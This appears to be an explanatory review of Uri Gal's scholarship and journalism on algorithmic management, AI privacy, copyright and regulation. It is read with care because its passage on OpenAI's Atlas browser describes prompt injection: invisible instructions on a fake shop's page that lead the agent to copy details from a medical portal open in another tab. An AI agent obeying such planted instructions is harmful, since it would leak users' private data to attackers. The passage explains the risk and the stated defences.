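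In *Toward Theoretical Rigor in Ethical Analysis*, Gal, Hansen and Lee (2022) argue that much of the ethical work on algorithmic decisions in information systems has no basis in theory. They recommend a structured comparison of three ethical theories and try it out on a system that an Australian bank uses. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by its relation to good character. In Ruth's case, a consequentialist would ask whether shorter waits for other callers outweigh the strain on staff, and a deontologist would ask whether she agreed to the scoring and can appeal. Virtue ethics alone does not settle either question, so the comparison fills a gap in the 2020 argument.

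*Beyond Prometheus*, an editorial on ethics in information systems, argues that the limitations of the three theories are most apparent in settings shaped by cultural diversity and by hierarchies of gender, class and race. For example, software that scores tone might mark Ruth down for her accent, and an analyst could apply all three theories without thinking to check for this.

*Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should* (Hannon, Ciriello and Gal, 2024) applies the same theories to people who refuse to use algorithms. Researchers call this refusal "algorithm aversion" and mostly attribute it to bias or irrationality. Hannon and colleagues argue that it may also come from people's values, and that such principled resistance could lead to systems that serve society better. An employee might accept that software would choose the right people for redundancy and still believe that people are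 owed a human decision. In an earlier paper, *Aversion vs. Abstinence* (2022), Hannon, Gal and Dar-Nimrod analysed open-ended answers about a possible future system and found both reluctance and receptiveness.

Some refusals are surely principled, but it is hard to tell which. *An anatomy of algorithm aversion* lists a negative moral or emotional reaction as only one of five causes, alongside others such as a desire for agency and ignorance about why algorithms perform well. In *Partner or Rival?*, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026) found in an experiment with 432 employees that greater conflict between AI recommendations and human judgement increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs. Someone might reject the AI's advice because doing so relieves that discomfort, and later describe the refusal as principled.

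Resistance may also inadvertently strengthen the systems workers oppose. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, researchers interviewed 37 managers of digital platforms about workers' resistance in food and grocery delivery, and found that the platforms noticed what workers did, interpreted it and responded. Whether resistance is constructive, as Hannon and colleagues hope, therefore depends a good deal on who interprets it and what they want.

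### Meaningful work under an algorithm

García Ruiz and Rocchi (2026) raise similar worries in *Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?*, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre used the word "practice" for a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as farming or nursing. Some of the rewards of a practice are available only to people who do it well, while money and status can come from almost any activity. Organisations need money to keep a practice going, but they tend to put making money first.

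García Ruiz and Rocchi argue that algorithmic management makes this worse by splitting work into tasks whose purpose workers may not see, encouraging workers to care more about ratings than excellence, and replacing conversations with automated messages. Their argument overlaps considerably with the 2020 article, but they do not cite Gal in their accepted manuscript, so there is no sign that they built on his work. The agreement between the two articles is not independent evidence of harm, because both start from virtue ethics and neither measures effects on workers.

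García Ruiz and Rocchi are more specific about remedies, setting out seven conditions that organisations should meet. These include giving workers enough freedom to shape their own jobs and a say in what counts as good work. Automated monitoring in a hospital, for instance, may tempt nurses to watch the numbers instead of the patient. It can also free up time for nurses to give each patient more careful attention, if the hospital lets them use it that way.

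They also discuss Lindsey Cameron's study of drivers who work through an app. Some drivers try to give passengers a good ride by offering water and choosing music carefully. They see the app as helpful and take pride in raising their rating from 4.8 to 4.9, though this brings no concrete benefit. Others want quick, well-paid trips, distrust the algorithm and keep their own records to check it.

This complicates the 2020 argument, because some drivers could still be generous under a system that is opaque and reduces service to a number, and could even use it to see how they were doing. Unlike in Ruth's case, the number came from passengers, who had experienced the service directly. García Ruiz and Rocchi conclude that workers share responsibility for making their work meaningful, even where the organisation gives them no support, which for the drivers meant buying the water themselves.

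## Public commentary on AI, privacy and work

Gal also writes for general readers, mostly in The Conversation, a non-profit news site where academics write the articles and journalists edit them. He raises concerns there about opacity and nudging, as he does in his research on people analytics, but he writes less about employees than about people who use chatbots or buy groceries. In *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* (2023), published about ten weeks after the chatbot's release, he argued that OpenAI had built it from other people's words without asking them.

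### The case against ChatGPT in February 2023

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Gal reported that OpenAI had trained it on about 300 billion words from books, articles, websites and posts, including personal information. OpenAI gathered the text by scraping, which means using software to copy web pages automatically. Gal thought that anyone who had written a blog post, reviewed a product or commented on an article online had probably contributed to it.

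Gal first objected that OpenAI had not asked people whether it could use their data. He called this "a clear violation of privacy", especially where the data was sensitive or could identify people, their families or their location. He thought that using public text could also breach contextual integrity, the principle that information should not be revealed outside the context in which it was shared. Suppose a man describes his gambling debts on a public support forum. He wrote the post for other gamblers and might reasonably object if it turned up in a chatbot's answer.

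Gal describes the principle of contextual integrity as a requirement that nobody reveal information outside its original context. That is stricter than the principle as developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which allows a new use if it fits the expectations under which people shared the information. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist.

He also said that OpenAI gave people no way to check whether it held their personal information or to ask for its deletion. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people these rights, though he noted that ChatGPT's compliance was still under debate. On copyright, he reported that ChatGPT had produced the first few passages of Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* when he prompted it. OpenAI had paid nothing for the text it scraped, although it was reportedly valued at US$29 billion and expected revenue of $1 billion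 by 2024.

The rest of the article is about information users enter themselves, such as a draft divorce agreement a lawyer might ask ChatGPT to review or code a programmer might paste in. Gal warned that OpenAI could use this material to train ChatGPT, which could then include it in answers to other people. He said the company's privacy policy also let it collect users' IP addresses, browser settings and browsing activity across websites, and share personal information with unspecified third parties without telling users. He advised readers to be extremely careful about what they typed. The Conversation asked OpenAI for comment but received no reply by its deadline.

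Most of these are factual claims that a reader could check. Gal's claim that scraping violated people's privacy and his suggestion that OpenAI owed the writers money are judgements, but he makes both in the same tone as the facts. The best-known figure is slightly off, though this doesn't affect his argument. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, gives 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 225 billion words by OpenAI's rule of thumb.

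### Whether OpenAI needed consent

Other specialists had similar concerns. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DataPrivacyWeek* quotes the privacy expert Alexander Hanff, who wanted OpenAI to disclose fully how it had collected its data.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it. ChatGPT returned to Italy four weeks later, after OpenAI had made several changes. In December 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million after finding, among other things, that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, and announced an appeal.

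The Garante therefore reached a conclusion close to Gal's, but the GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company can instead rely on "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights don't outweigh that purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers may be able to use this basis, case by case. California's privacy law exempts much publicly available information. Australia's regulator is less permissive and warned developers in October 2024 not to assume that they could train on personal information just because it was public.

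"Clear violation" was therefore too strong as a legal claim. It is easier to defend as an ethical one, but Gal doesn't address the main difficulty, which is that nobody could ask permission from everyone who has ever posted online. Search engines also copy pages without asking, but they send visitors back to the sites they copy and let site owners opt out. The better complaint against OpenAI may be that it offered people little in return and, at first, no easy way to opt out.

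*Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests a more practical remedy, which is to stop collecting data by default.

### Deletion, copyright and payment since 2023

In April 2023, OpenAI began to offer some of what Gal had found missing. It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information. Correcting a mistake is harder because a model doesn't store facts about a person in an editable record. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date.

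Whether conversations are deleted can depend on more than a company's policy. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its obligation to keep new conversations ended that September.

Gal was right that the training text included copyrighted work, but this doesn't make the training unlawful. OpenAI maintains that training on public web pages is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 a US judge accepted that defence for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, because it had used books to make something very different from them. He did not extend the defence to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

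Reproducing a text differs from learning from it. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because its models had memorised German song lyrics and ChatGPT repeated them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling. The *Catch-22* example is therefore probably the strongest part of Gal's copyright complaint. He originally used a different example, reporting that ChatGPT had produced the opening of Peter Carey's *True History of the Kelly Gang*. The passage wasn't in the book, according to a correction in Sydney Business Insights' *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare*. The mistake supports his point that ChatGPT is often inaccurate, but evidently nobody had compared its output with the novel.

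OpenAI has since paid some of its sources. In *OpenAI's data hunger raises privacy concerns* (2024), Gal lists partnerships with *Time*, the *Financial Times*, Axel Springer, *Le Monde*, Prisa Media and Condé Nast. These deals resolve his complaint about payment for large publishers, but not for individuals such as people who wrote product reviews. He also had a new worry, that OpenAI might use the partnerships to learn what each reader looks at and build detailed profiles, though he conceded twice that there was no evidence it planned to do so.

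### What users type

Since April 2023, ChatGPT users have been able to change a setting to stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. Gal's article didn't describe this option, which the lawyer with the divorce agreement can use if she knows about it. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

Gal's warning that one user's text might appear in another's answer was plausible, since models can memorise some of what they train on. But a software fault, rather than memorisation, caused the first well-known leak, in March 2023. The fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. A setting that stops training on users' conversations would not have prevented the leak.

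In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence and is not a finding against it. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

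### Chatbots that sell, and agents that act

Gal next considered how companies might use this information in *Meta's new AI chatbot is yet another tool for harvesting data* (May 2025). He imagined a graduate who tells Meta's chatbot about her anxiety in job interviews and then sees advertisements for anxiety medication on Instagram. He also imagined the chatbot recommending a brand of energy drink without disclosing that the brand had paid for the recommendation. In reply to earlier criticism, Meta had said that its app gave users "transparency and control".

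Part of this came true within months, when Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements. According to Fortune (2025), the company called this a "natural progression", and its privacy manager, Christy Harris, said people already assumed it was happening. But Meta said it would not use conversations about health this way, which would rule out Gal's example if the company keeps its word.

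Gal contrasted Meta with companies that rely on subscriptions, and gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a more careful approach to privacy. That contrast weakened in August 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. Training a model isn't the same as targeting advertisements, but a company that charges its users may still want their data.

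In October 2025, Gal reviewed ChatGPT Atlas in *OpenAI's Atlas browser promises ultimate convenience*. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, which can answer questions and also take actions for its user, such as booking a flight. Gal's main worry was prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page for the agent to read. A fake shop's page might contain invisible instructions to copy details from a medical portal open in another tab. Browsers normally keep sites separate to prevent this, but an agent that can see every tab bypasses that separation.

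OpenAI itself accepted that agents were susceptible to such attacks. But Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) describes limits that Gal leaves out. OpenAI said that the agent couldn't run code, download files or use saved autofill data, and that users would have to watch it carry out some sensitive tasks. Gal had named autofill as a way in for attackers. He also suggested that OpenAI might one day use browsing data for advertising. Knowledge at Wharton discusses the company's later move towards advertising, but that move doesn't prove that OpenAI uses browsing data for this purpose.

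In January 2026, Gal wrote about Olive, the chatbot of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. Woolworths had announced that a new version, built with Google, would plan meals and put items in customers' online baskets, though customers would still approve and pay for each order. In *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026), Gal argued that the system would have made many of the decisions before customers approved the order. Shoppers can't easily notice a cheaper brand of pasta that Olive never showed them, whereas they can recognise an advertisement and ignore it.

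A household's meals can also reveal illness, religion or money trouble. Google said it didn't train models on this customer data, an assurance Gal thought important but insufficient. He argued that consent gives little protection because people agree once and the profiling goes on for years. This is a considerable change from 2023, when his first complaint was that OpenAI didn't ask for consent. The change is probably right, since most people click "agree" without reading.

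Olive was in the news again that March for talking about its "mother". Gal explains in *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the remarks apparently came from a script people had written years earlier. Olive also gave wrong prices, possibly because the language model was poorly connected to current data. Gal holds the company responsible in either case. He cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

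### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Gal favours more regulation of AI. He set out his fullest proposals in *'AI agents' promise to arrange your finances, do your taxes* (January 2025). He argued that governments should agree on common rules for agents that deal with each other across borders. He also argued that companies should log every decision an agent makes, keep people involved in crucial ones and let users override the agent. His example is an agent that buys life insurance by negotiating with insurers' agents. If a more capable agent gets the better deal, the customer pays a higher premium and may never find out why. In later articles he also called for independent security audits, rules on who is liable when an agent goes wrong, and limits on commercial influence over what agents recommend.

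Gal distrusts the AI industry's advice on policy. OpenAI had claimed that AI could add A$115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030. In *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), he called the evidence thin and said that the full economic effects might take decades, as they did with computers and the internet. He cited studies in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for less than 5% of work hours. His argument was about how fast organisations adapt, a limit that better models don't remove by themselves, though the comparison with earlier technologies looks less safe now that AI has improved so quickly. He also urged Australia to use several data centre suppliers so that none could threaten to withhold investment.

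In December 2025 Australia's government published a National AI Plan. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) report that the plan abandoned mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and relied on existing law, with a new A$30 million safety institute. Their commentary, also published in the *Otago Daily Times* as *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, lists privacy rights among unfinished reforms. Digital Rights Watch (2025), a campaign group, objected that the plan offered aspirations instead of concrete commitments. Gal responded to the plan that week with a column, *The new National AI Plan gets the balance wrong*, in *The Examiner* and the *Canberra Times*.

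Australia had already amended its privacy law in late 2024. The amendments let people sue over serious invasions of privacy and, from 10 December 2026, require organisations to explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. They did not create the general right to deletion that Gal had pointed to in Europe.

Gal gives no view on whether AI might kill very large numbers of people or escape human control for good in the eight articles discussed here, which date from February 2023 to March 2026. He does criticise OpenAI for opposing a Californian safety bill in 2024, which the state's governor later vetoed. The bill was largely about catastrophic harm, but Gal describes it only as setting "basic safety standards" and spends most of the article on privacy, so his criticism doesn't establish a position on extinction.

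Gal comes closest to discussing AI alignment, the study of how to make a system pursue the goals people intend, in the January 2025 article. He warns of "systemic risks" from agents that follow conflicting rules and says that companies must keep agents "aligned with human values", but he doesn't say how they should do this or how likely they are to fail.

### Work, refugees and sustainability

Gal wrote about work for the public before he wrote about ChatGPT. Government Executive republished his article *The Limits of 'People Analytics' in Reshaping the Workforce* with a subtitle saying that algorithms "won't necessarily lead to utopian workplaces". In June 2023 he wrote about companies replacing staff with AI to cut costs, despite problems with the results. In his article on OpenAI's economic claims, he argues that students who let AI do their thinking may never learn to think independently,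 much as employees who follow software get little practice in judgement.

Seven further pieces appear under his name on Sydney Business Insights, a site run by the University of Sydney Business School. *Partnering for refugee employment* makes a business case for hiring refugees. According to its summary, most of them do well at work and benefit their employers. The other six pieces are about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment. These six cover decent work, data collection, cities, net zero emissions, controlled burning of forests and sustainable investment.

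The site's list gives no co-authors or dates. The pieces on decent work and data collection are close to his research, but the one on a mathematical model for burning forests is far from it and may well describe other people's work.

### Republication

The Conversation lets other outlets reprint its articles free under a Creative Commons licence, and they have reprinted many of Gal's. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, ran the ChatGPT article, and the Jamaica Gleaner ran the one on OpenAI's data in September 2024. The reprints widened his readership but add no evidence for the articles' claims.

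Mistakes also persist in reprints. Route Fifty's American reprint of *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* still includes the false Peter Carey example. Both that reprint and the copy on Gal's university's website have "textual integrity" where he meant "contextual integrity".

Editors also change the headlines. The Australian site Open Forum called his first Woolworths article *You'll eat what you're sold* and introduced it with a complaint that AI "was supposed to cure cancer". Gal had not written this, and had said that the new Olive would save many households time.
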